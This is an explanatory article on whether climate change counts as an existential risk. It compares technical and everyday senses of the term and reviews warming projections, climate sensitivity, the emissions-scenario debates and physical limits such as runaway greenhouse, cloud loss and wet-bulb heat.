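# Is climate change an existential risk? What the science says, what the public believes and how the news reports it

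## What does it mean to call climate change an existential risk?

Climate change is the long-term shift in temperature, rainfall, ice and sea level that people are causing, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Burning these fuels releases carbon dioxide, which, with other greenhouse gases, traps heat near the Earth's surface. Academics who study dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Politicians, judges and activists often call climate change an existential threat, but some climate scientists think the phrase is misleading. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement is about the word "existential", which has a technical meaning and a looser everyday one.

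### The technical sense

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and most later work builds on this definition. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, calls it the canonical definition. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk more briefly in *The Precipice*, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

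Extinction fits both, and so do some outcomes with survivors. If civilization collapsed and nobody ever rebuilt it, people might live on for thousands of years as scattered farmers or foragers, but the collapse would still count because it would close off nearly everything that later generations could have had. A disaster from which humanity recovers does not count, however many people it kills. But Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, said in Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?* that it is an "abuse of the phrase" to include outcomes in which humanity still exists. He prefers the term "global catastrophic risk."

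*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper that calls for more research on the worst climate outcomes, proposed working definitions, including one that puts a number on that term. The table below lists them alongside the two outcomes that Bostrom and Ord had in mind.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Existential for Bostrom and Ord? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No humans survive | Yes |
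| Unrecoverable collapse | Civilization breaks down and the survivors never rebuild it | Yes |
| Global catastrophe | 25% of the world's population dies, and critical systems such as food suffer severe disruption, within years or decades | Only if the damage is permanent and drastic |
| Global decimation | 10% or more of the population dies, with the same kind of disruption | Only if the damage is permanent and drastic |
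| Societal collapse | States fail or fragment, quickly and for a long time, with a large loss of capital; deaths can rise on a large scale | Only if humanity as a whole never recovers |

Of today's population, 25% is roughly two billion people and 10% is roughly 800 million. Kemp and colleagues concede that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% to mark a loss that has some historical precedent and 25% to mark a loss that has none.

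Kemp and his colleagues deliberately left "existential risk" off their own list of terms. They argue that the usual definition is "deeply ambiguous", because nobody can say what would destroy humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is, which is a question about values. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then work out its potential in a very long worldwide conversation that he calls the Long Reflection. In a 2023 chapter, Kemp objects that people would then have to reduce risks that they could define only afterwards. Bostrom's later definition is more specific. It counts as existential any threat that stops humanity from stably reaching "technological maturity", meaning the greatest feasible control over nature and the highest feasible economic output. Kemp finds the result odd. If endless economic growth would wreck the planet, then growth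 is an existential risk. But choosing to stop growing in order to avoid the wreck would also be an existential catastrophe under this definition, because humanity would never reach technological maturity.

The objection is strongest for intermediate outcomes, such as a stable and comfortable society that has stopped expanding, and weaker for the climate outcomes that people worry about. Whatever they think about economic growth, few people would deny that a small surviving population with no prospect of rebuilding had lost most of its future. Still, researchers have no way to measure potential, whereas they can count deaths and failed states, at least in principle. That is a good reason for scientific work to distinguish between extinction, catastrophe and collapse.

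Kemp and his co-authors also distinguish between extinction risk and extinction threats. Extinction risk is the overall probability that humans die out within a stated period, from any cause. An extinction threat is anything that plausibly and significantly contributes to that probability. Climate change could be such a threat even if it couldn't kill everyone directly, for example by making a nuclear war more likely or by leaving the survivors of one unable to recover. Ord calls this an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one. *Existential Change*, a chapter on climate in existential risk studies, adds that the question "is climate change an existential risk?" is badly put, since the answer is a matter of likelihood rather than yes or no.

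### The everyday sense

Outside this small field, people use "existential" for a threat to the existence of almost anything, such as a company, a language, a country or a way of life. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) builds on that usage. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of a subject, which may be a person, a community, a nation state or humanity, by endangering survival or basic human needs. A threat to well-being alone is not enough. By this standard, which is much broader than Bostrom's, a drought that leaves one village without water is an existential risk for that village. Huggel and colleagues also observed that in public debate people apply the word to dangers that scientists would rate as "high" or "very high".

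Political leaders have used the term "existential" freely. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in New York in September 2018, "We face a direct existential threat", according to the speech text in UNFCCC's *UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres Calls for Climate Leadership*. (UNFCCC refers to both the UN's climate treaty and the office that runs it.) Joe Biden, then US president, spoke in 2021 of the "existential crisis of our time". At COP31, the UN climate conference held in Turkey in November 2026, Guterres (2026), in *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, called the present course "the path to mutually assured destruction", borrowing a phrase from nuclear strategy.

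The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, called climate change an existential threat in July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked it what international law requires of states on climate change, after a campaign that 27 students in Fiji started and Vanuatu's government took up. In a unanimous advisory opinion, the 15 judges described melting ice, rising seas, more intense extreme weather and the irreversible loss of biodiversity, and wrote that these consequences "underscore the urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". For the science, they relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research, and met some of its scientists in private before ruling (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2025, *ICJ*).

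Those effects are grave, but they fall short of human extinction, so the sentence makes most sense in the everyday meaning. It is harder to read the closing words of the court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, that way. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, he spoke of "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life". Taken literally, that covers far more than humanity. The IPCC's most recent report names many serious risks, but human extinction is not one of them, according to MIT Climate's public explainer *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023). The court's opinion carries legal weight, although it does not bind states. It adds no evidence about the probability of extinction beyond the science the judges cited.

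Small island states have the clearest claim to the word, and their leaders were using it long before most others. At COP31, Delgado and Fraser (2026), in *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*, described a bloc of tiny countries facing a crisis "that threatens their existence". Maina Talia of Tuvalu, an atoll nation in the Pacific, said at the time of the same talks that "we are here for the survival of our people", in an interview with Sefeti (2026), in *Tuvalu’s Maina Talia*. IPCC authors are sparing with the term, but this is one of the places where they use it. Huggel and colleagues searched the panel's 2022 report on impacts and found "existential" in three contexts:

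- rising seas, as a threat to small island states and low-lying coasts
- "loss and damage", the negotiators' name for harm that countries can no longer avoid or adapt to
- relocation, which can threaten people's identity, citizenship and sense of place

Even for a country, existence can mean more than one thing. Several island governments worry that their countries would legally cease to be states if the sea covered their land. But according to IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the ICJ judges found that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". So a country might lose its territory and keep its seat at the UN while its people lived elsewhere.

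### One sentence, two meanings

Whether climate change is an "existential threat" depends on whose existence is meant. A negotiator from Tuvalu who called it one would be right in the everyday sense. Adam Schlosser, a climate scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT Climate that the sea level rise now in prospect could force island peoples to retreat or even abandon their homelands, which he called "an existential threat to them". But he rates the chances of human extinction as "very low, if not zero". If he is right, the same claim in a paper on extinction would be false, or so nearly false that nobody should make it without giving a probability. Tuvalu has about ten thousand inhabitants. If all of them had to leave, a nation would lose its home, but the number displaced would be a tiny fraction of the deaths that count even as global decimation.

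Experts also use the term in different senses. Michael Mann, a climatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Gizmodo that there is no question that climate change is an existential threat. He added that extinction seems very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios, but that he finds it easy to imagine a collapse of civilization. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said, "I don't think it's an existential threat to humanity", in an interview excerpted in UCLA's *Daniel Swain in Grist*. The two may differ little about extinction, even though only Mann calls climate change an existential threat. Opinion polls and headlines can be ambiguous in the same way. A person who agrees that climate change is an existential threat may expect humans to die out, or may be thinking of the threat to a country such as Tuvalu.

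### The climate vocabulary

In climate science, warming means the rise in global average surface temperature above the 1850–1900 level. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Kemp and colleagues define "extreme climate change" as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100.

How far the temperature rises depends first on how much greenhouse gas people emit. Nobody can predict that decades ahead, so researchers feed climate models with emissions scenarios, which are assumed paths of future emissions, not forecasts. The scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment included RCP2.6, which has low emissions, and RCP8.5, which has the highest. The sixth assessment includes a successor to RCP8.5 called SSP5-8.5.

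The second unknown is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C. It describes uncertainty in terms with fixed probabilities, which Kemp sets out. In its sixth assessment, climate sensitivity is likely (66–100% probability) to be between 2.5 and 4 °C, very likely (90–100%) to be between 2 and 5 °C, and virtually certain (99–100%) to exceed 1.5 °C.

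In IPCC reports, a "likely" range can leave up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it, and a "very likely" range up to one in ten. That is acceptable for most purposes, but it may not be for extinction, because the outcomes that matter most fall outside the range. The risk of these improbable but very harmful outcomes is called tail risk. For climate sensitivity, very high values are more probable than very low ones. IPCC reports also give a level of "confidence" in a finding, from very low to very high. This is a judgement about how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, and it has no percentage attached.

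A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system changes in a self-sustaining and often irreversible way. The West Antarctic ice sheet is a standard example. Past its tipping point, it would keep shrinking, and returning the temperature to today's level would not restore it. An ice sheet can tip without setting off runaway warming. UCLA's Swain complained about a popular notion that warming itself becomes self-sustaining at some level, which he said is not how physical scientists understand the climate.

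Whether climate change could end humanity or permanently ruin its future depends on how hot the planet could become, how the heat would kill people or bring down the farms and governments that keep them alive, and how probable that whole sequence is. Researchers can study each of these separately. What the public believes about the danger and what the news reports are different kinds of questions, which researchers answer with surveys and studies of news coverage.

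## How hot could it get?

If governments keep today's climate policies, the planet will probably be between 2 and 3.5 °C warmer in 2100 than it was in 1850–1900. The best estimates are a little under 3 °C. The outcome could differ from them because nobody knows precisely how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how strongly the temperature will respond, or how much of the carbon will stay in the air instead of ending up in forests, soils and oceans.

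### Where current policies lead

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries have promised with what the Paris Agreement would require. Its October 2026 report put emissions for 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. This total counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). But it is too early to say that emissions have peaked. Emissions from fossil fuels rose again in 2025, and a drop in emissions from land use, partly because fewer forests burned, offset the increase. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, warned in a thread that land-use emissions are highly uncertain and vary from year to year.

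RTL Today's *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026) reported that UNEP's main projections for 2100 are 2.8 °C of warming on current policies and 2.6 °C if countries deliver their latest pledges in full. Rogelj gives 2.1 °C for the most optimistic case, in which countries also reach their net-zero targets. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that adds up the effects of governments' policies and targets, published a second set of projections in November in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

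| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker | Climate Action Tracker's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to current policies | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C | 2.2–3.4 °C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.1–3.2 °C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | – | 2.1 °C | 1.7–2.6 °C |
| Meet every target they have announced, including net zero | 2.1 °C | 1.9 °C | 1.5–2.4 °C |

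The estimates in the two columns are closer than they look because they measure different things. UNEP has usually reported a level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, and Rogelj describes the new figure that way, saying current policies keep warming "below 2.8°C". If the figure has that meaning, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of more than 2.8°C of warming. Climate Action Tracker reports a central estimate.

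Small year-to-year changes in these estimates mean little. UNEP's figure for current policies fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in 2025, but changes in method accounted for 0.1 °C of the drop, according to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The figure for pledges rose from 2.3–2.5 °C in 2025 to 2.6 °C in 2026. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributed the rise to the formal withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) reports that Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies was 2.7 °C from 2021 to 2024, fell to 2.6 °C in 2025 and is now 2.7 °C again. The group attributes most of the latest change to better data, not to new policies.

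A rule of thumb from UNEP's summary, reprinted in the environmental blog Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), helps explain why the projections cluster where they do. Every five years of emissions at the current level put about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide into the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. About fifteen such periods remain before 2100, which would add 1.5 °C to the roughly 1.4 °C of warming so far. So if emissions stayed at that level for the rest of the century, warming in 2100 would be around 2.9 °C. It would reach 4 or 5 °C by then only if emissions grew a great deal or the climate responded more strongly than scientists expect.

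Emissions could also fall faster than current policies imply. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all the growth in global power demand in 2025, and thinks global emissions may be about to peak. But it also says governments in the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their climate policies "at a staggering level". At the low end, UNEP no longer thinks it possible to keep warming to 1.5 °C without a substantial overshoot. The best path it still considers possible has a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C and about a 50% chance of bringing it back to 1.5 °C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Countries would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently, which is eight years of emissions at today's rate. UNEP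 doubts that they can remove so much.

### How strongly the temperature responds

Even a perfect forecast of emissions would leave a wide range of temperatures. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount, the climate sensitivity, so a simple formula gives the eventual warming:

warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 280)

Here S is the climate sensitivity in °C, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm is the concentration before industrialization. The logarithm is the number of times the concentration has doubled. At 560 ppm it has doubled once, so the warming equals S.

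A concentration of 700 ppm would be 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, or 1.32 doublings. With the IPCC's best estimate of S, 3 °C, the planet would eventually warm by about 4 °C. If S were 4.5 °C, the same concentration would produce about 6 °C of warming, with no difference in human behaviour.

The formula gives the warming at equilibrium, after the oceans have warmed for centuries, so the temperature in any given year will usually be lower. It also covers only carbon dioxide. Methane and other gases add warming, while sulphur pollution from smokestacks reflects sunlight and offsets some of it. At today's concentration of roughly 430 ppm, the formula gives 1.9 °C of warming with S = 3, compared with the about 1.4 °C the world has experienced.

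How likely is a value as high as 4.5 °C? Scientists estimate the sensitivity from several kinds of evidence: the physics of clouds and water vapour, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the temperatures and carbon dioxide levels of the distant past. Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined all of them in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), on which the IPCC drew heavily for its sixth assessment. The two distributions are much alike:

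| | Central 66% range | Central 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, main calculation | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, widest limits after testing their assumptions | 2.3–4.5 °C | 2.0–5.7 °C |
| IPCC sixth assessment | 2.5–4 °C | 2–5 °C |

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues give an 18% probability that the sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC range they quote in the sentence before. If the probability outside the IPCC's "likely" range is split equally between the two ends, about 17% lies above 4 °C and about 5% above 5 °C. A smooth curve through those points puts roughly 9% above 4.5 °C. The same method applied to the main calculation by Sherwood and colleagues gives about 7%. The IPCC's terms are loose enough to allow 18%, but only with an oddly shaped distribution.

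The 18% figure resembles the least favourable test in the 2020 study, where the upper limit of the 66% range is 4.5 °C, leaving about a 17% chance of a higher value. If that is where the 18% came from, Kemp and colleagues presented a stress test as if it were the main finding. A fairer figure is a bit under one in ten. This halves the risk, but the risk still isn't small, because at 700 ppm there would be something like a 7–9% chance of 6 °C or more in the long run.

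### How much carbon stays in the air

Plants, soils and oceans have so far absorbed about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. If they absorbed a smaller share, or began to release carbon themselves, the same emissions would leave more carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists call these effects carbon-cycle feedbacks.

Kemp and colleagues list three worrying feedbacks. Thawing Arctic permafrost releases carbon dioxide and methane. Droughts and fires in the Amazon release carbon dioxide from the forest. And natural carbon sinks, which have slowed warming so far, seem to be weakening somewhat. Climate models often omit such feedbacks or represent them as growing in proportion to warming, but some may start abruptly past a threshold. Kemp and colleagues also acknowledge that other feedbacks may dampen the warming.

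SSP2-4.5, a scenario with medium emissions, leaves about 600 ppm of carbon dioxide in the air in 2100. With S = 3, the formula gives 3.3 °C of warming in the long run. If weaker sinks and thawing soils added another 100 ppm, a figure chosen only for illustration, the eventual warming would be 4 °C. A sensitivity of 4.5 °C instead of 3 °C would add about 1.6 °C at 600 ppm, so how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide matters more here than a rather large surprise in the carbon cycle. The two can coincide, though, because a hotter planet thaws more permafrost.

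Uncertainty about the climate system can matter more than the difference between one emissions scenario and the next. Kemp and colleagues found that the hottest quarter of model results for SSP3-7.0, the scenario with the second-highest emissions in the IPCC's sixth assessment, is substantially warmer than the coolest quarter for SSP5-8.5, the scenario with the highest.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

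Much of the alarming research on climate change, and much of the criticism of it, concerns the emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 is the extra energy the atmosphere would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. To reach that level, the scenario assumes that the world keeps turning to coal and burns about five times as much by the end of the century as it does now. The central estimate of warming by 2100 is about 4.5 °C.

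The scenario was meant to explore a high-risk future, but many researchers used it to represent "business as usual", the world's course without new climate policies. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), a commentary in *Nature*. They considered a fivefold increase in coal use highly unlikely, since coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper. Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie argued in *Distorting the view of our climate future* (2021) that climate research had come to depend on outdated scenarios.

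The criticism extends to SSP3-7.0, which Kemp and colleagues used to map future heat in *Climate Endgame*. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022), a response to that paper, called a world that still runs largely on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy "an implausible future". SSP3-7.0 also assumes a population of nearly 13 billion and, like RCP8.5, a fivefold increase in coal use, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Burgess and his colleagues compared the scenarios with the International Energy Agency's projections of emissions under governments' stated policies, which the agency has repeatedly had to revise downwards. Emissions in SSP3-7.0 are vastly higher than in those projections. They proposed SSP2-4.5 as a plausible high end, with a "very likely" range of 2.1–3.5 °C of warming in 2100.

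Kemp and colleagues had pointed out that, of all the IPCC's pathways, RCP8.5 most closely matched total emissions up to that time, and that faster economic growth than economists expect would make it more likely. But the match to past emissions is weak support for RCP8.5, because the scenarios differ little in their early years and a lot after 2050, when RCP8.5 depends on enormous growth in coal use. Kemp and colleagues had themselves said that cheaper renewables and new policies might stop emissions from following RCP8.5.

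*Reply to Burgess et al.* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concedes that emissions on the scale of SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 "appear unlikely", but argues that the world could still reach the temperatures of those scenarios if the Earth responds more strongly than expected or people go on emitting for longer. It also warns against too much trust in long-term forecasts of any kind, since even superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, do poorly at predicting political events more than a year ahead.

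Both routes are physically possible, but one is slower. Under SSP2-4.5, the chance of warming above 3.5 °C in 2100 is only about 5%, so reaching 4.5 °C by then would require the climate to respond far more strongly to emissions than expected. The slower route does not require this, because by UNEP's rule of thumb, today's emissions warm the world by 0.02 °C a year, which would bring it to 4.5 °C in about 2180. People would have to burn fossil fuels at the present rate for another century and a half, which is not a safe prediction either. But the world could eventually reach the temperatures of RCP8.5 without that scenario's coal boom.

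### The scenarios that replace it

In April 2026 the researchers who design the scenarios withdrew SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. That modelling will feed into an IPCC report expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. They wrote that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

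Donald Trump, the US president, falsely claimed in a post that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. A scenario can't be wrong in the way that a forecast can, although it can become too unlikely to be useful. The IPCC also doesn't write the scenarios. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that a separate research collaboration, ScenarioMIP, coordinates them.

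In the new collection, the highest scenario has lower emissions than its predecessor, and the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C. A medium scenario, in which governments continue with current policies, replaces "business as usual". It leads to about 2.9 °C of warming, according to *cmip7 emissions scenarios out for ipcc ar7*, a summary on an online forum. This is close to the estimates from UNEP and Climate Action Tracker.

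The models will also handle the carbon cycle differently. In the previous round, most used a preset concentration of carbon dioxide. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modellers to feed in emissions instead and let the model calculate how much carbon stays in the air. If a model's forests and soils start to release carbon, the extra carbon will now raise its temperature.

Extreme warming is still possible even though SSP5-8.5 has been withdrawn. Warming under the new high scenario could exceed 4 °C by 2100 if the climate proves sensitive to greenhouse gases, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, a consortium of modelling groups. The plausibility of this scenario is now disputed too. Its designers describe it as exploratory, a future "resulting from deep political, technological, and structural deviation from current trends" (quoted by Pielke). Jean-François Lamarque, a climate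 scientist who commented on a draft, found the upward bend in its emissions hard to justify. In *Fool Us Once* (September 2026), Pielke accused Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using the new scenarios to bring back RCP8.5, because they had called the scenarios "forecasts" and found them alarming.

Pielke is right that nobody should read the high scenario as a forecast, but it is still worth studying. To judge whether climate change could threaten humanity, we need to know what would happen in the worst plausible conditions, and a scenario in which politics goes badly wrong for decades is a reasonable candidate.

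Policy and technology have lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7 °C, according to the version of *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) on the climate website Skeptical Science. That estimate starts from the average of the full range of no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment, about 3.5 °C. The new medium scenario is about 1.7 °C below RCP8.5, but *On the death of RCP8.5* warns against treating the whole difference as progress, because the world was probably never on course for RCP8.5. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how much the world would have warmed without the changes in policy and technology.

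### Warming after 2100

Nearly all of these figures stop at 2100, a date with no physical significance. It was far off when climate modelling began, but a child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100. Kemp and colleagues argue that the cut-off leads people to underestimate both long-term warming and catastrophic outcomes.

Temperatures stop rising only around the time carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much from the air as they put in. On the lowest path that UNEP considers still possible, emissions reach net zero and the temperature peaks in about 2050. Under current policies, emissions don't reach net zero this century, and Climate Action Tracker notes that temperatures continue to rise after 2100. If the world reached 2.7 °C in 2100 and then emitted carbon dioxide at half of today's rate for another hundred years, that would add about 1 °C by UNEP's rule of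 thumb, for a total of about 3.7 °C in 2200.

The IPCC's sixth assessment extended some of its scenarios to 2300. For SSP2-4.5, which Burgess and colleagues proposed as a plausible high end, it projected warming of 2.3–4.6 °C by that year. The top of that range is more than a degree above the top of the range for 2100, 3.5 °C, even though emissions in this scenario fall in the second half of the century and eventually cease. Van Vuuren and colleagues extend the new scenarios to 2500.

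Projections that far ahead are a poor guide to what people will do. In 2200 they may have cheap ways to pull carbon dioxide out of the air, or they may have lost the ability to do so at all. But the physics of the delay is well understood, and it matters because existential risk concerns permanent losses, whether they happen before or after 2100. The planet has not stayed more than 2 °C above its preindustrial temperature in the past 2.6 million years, which includes the whole history of our species.

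## Could warming make the Earth uninhabitable?

Under current policies the planet will probably warm by a little under 3 °C by 2100, and no known physical process would make the whole Earth uninhabitable at that temperature. Much greater warming would be more dangerous, but burning fossil fuels almost certainly can't boil away the oceans. It might destroy the clouds that shade the subtropical seas, though probably only if carbon dioxide reached at least twice the level expected in 2100 under a medium scenario. For hours at a time, some places are already too hot and humid for a resting human body to cope. But it would take more than 10 °C of warming to expose most of today's population to the deadliest combinations of heat and humidity.

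### Boiling oceans

Water vapour amplifies warming because it is a greenhouse gas and warmer air holds more of it. But a hotter surface also radiates more heat to space, which normally stops the warming. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, call it a common misconception that this feedback could continue until the seas boiled.

A true runaway requires a ceiling on how much heat the planet can lose. In a very steamy atmosphere, the heat that reaches space comes from a high layer of air whose temperature no longer depends on the surface, so the ground can go on warming without the planet losing any more energy. The ceiling is around 300 watts per square metre. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than that loses its oceans and keeps heating until its surface reaches about 1,100 °C, when it glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

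The Earth absorbs about 239 watts per square metre. Carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter, but it doesn't add sunlight, so it can't push the planet over the ceiling. In the calculations that Goldblatt and Watson review, even carbon dioxide at a hundred times the pressure of today's whole atmosphere isn't enough. The Earth would have to become much darker, reflecting 16% of sunlight instead of 30%, which would add 45 watts. Removing every low cloud would add 25 watts, and turning all the land into ocean would add another 5.

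Goldblatt and Watson were partly answering the climate scientist James Hansen, who wrote in 2009 that burning all the coal, oil, gas, tar sands and tar shale would make a Venus-like runaway greenhouse effect "a dead certainty". Hansen and his colleagues then ran their own simulations and found, in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), that "no plausible human-made greenhouse gas forcing" could cause one.

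Goldblatt and Watson do not rule out a runaway, because scientists poorly understand clouds and humidity in such hot air. But the energy-budget argument against it is strong, and later work agrees. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) describes the runaway as "likely unreachable" while the Sun is no brighter than today. The Sun is slowly brightening, so the runaway will come eventually. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) cites two climate model estimates of when, about 1.1 and 2.2 billion years from now.

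### The moist greenhouse

A planet can also become far too hot for people without crossing that ceiling. In a "moist greenhouse", water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space, so the planet loses its oceans over geological time. Today a cold layer of air keeps nearly all the water below it. Gomez-Leal, Kaltenegger and colleagues (2019) found in *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* that this barrier fails when the average surface temperature reaches 47 °C, about 31 °C above today's. The heat would kill everyone long before the oceans were lost.

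An older calculation found that this would take more than 10,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. In *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016) needed only 1,520 ppm in simulations of a planet covered entirely by ocean, with no seasons or sea ice. At 770 ppm, the planet's climate still resembled the Earth's. At 1,520 ppm, the winds that carry air around the tropics weakened, tall clouds that trap heat spread across the region, and the average surface temperature jumped to more than 57 °C. When the researchers cut the carbon dioxide back to 770 ppm, the planet stayed hot.

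However, the simulated planet started out about 6 °C warmer than the real one. In another version of the same model, warming the Earth by that much takes four times as much carbon dioxide, so 1,520 ppm on the simulated planet is equivalent to about 6,000 ppm on the real Earth. That other version became unstable somewhere between 4,480 and 8,960 ppm, a range that includes this estimate. The lowest threshold quoted in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* is also equivalent to about 6,000 ppm, which is about ten times the concentration expected in 2100 under SSP2-4.5, the medium scenario.

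People would struggle to raise carbon dioxide to 6,000 ppm. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) quotes an estimate that burning all available fossil fuels would double the pre-industrial concentration 2.75 times by 2300, or to about 1,900 ppm. Hansen and his colleagues use a much larger figure for the fuel in the ground, about 15,000 billion tonnes of carbon. If two-thirds of that stayed in the air, the concentration would approach 5,000 ppm. But at today's rate of roughly 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year, burning it all would take almost 1,400 years, and the oceans would be absorbing carbon dioxide all that time.

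### Losing the clouds

Stratocumulus clouds are low, bright sheets that cover large areas of cool subtropical ocean, such as those off California and Peru, and shade about 6.5% of the Earth's surface. Their tops lose heat to the drier air above, and the chilled air sinks and stirs up moisture from the sea, which replenishes the cloud. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead send more heat back down, so the cloud tops cool less and the supply of moisture weakens.

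Global climate models can't simulate the stirring directly, because it happens in eddies tens of metres across and the models divide the world into boxes tens of kilometres wide. In 2019 researchers published simulations fine enough to include the eddies. The sheets broke up into scattered clouds when carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 ppm, and the extra sunlight warmed the planet by a further 8 °C or so. According to Salazar and Tziperman (2023), the sheets in those simulations could be either intact or broken up at any level between about 300 and 1,200 ppm. So once they had broken up, they re-formed only when carbon dioxide fell well below today's level.

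The 8 °C would come on top of the warming from the carbon dioxide itself. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, 1,200 ppm would eventually warm the planet by 6.3 °C, so the total would be about 14 °C.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues give this result as an example of a dangerous surprise, though they call such effects "largely speculative". They wrote that carbon dioxide could approach the threshold by the end of the century. That was a fair description of SSP5-8.5, a scenario its designers have since withdrawn. If carbon dioxide keeps rising by about 2.5 ppm a year, as it has recently, it will take around three centuries to reach the 1,200 ppm threshold, or somewhat less if methane and other gases contribute.

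The threshold is uncertain. The simulations covered a small patch of ocean, and the researchers had to assume how air movements across the rest of the planet would respond. When they assumed that the flow of air sinking onto the clouds would weaken as the world warmed, the clouds broke up at 1,400 or even 2,200 ppm. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, lists cloud loss among the extreme possibilities that nobody has yet ruled out. Cloud loss is the most worrying of the known physical surprises, because there is enough fossil fuel in the ground to reach the threshold.

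### Heat the body cannot shed

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it through the skin, mostly by sweating when the air is hot. Sweat cools less in humid air, so researchers measure humid heat with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Human skin is normally at 35 °C or below. If the wet-bulb temperature stays above 35 °C, heat flows into the body, and shade, wind and water don't help. Sherwood and Huber argued that several hours of this would be fatal even for fit people who are used to heat.

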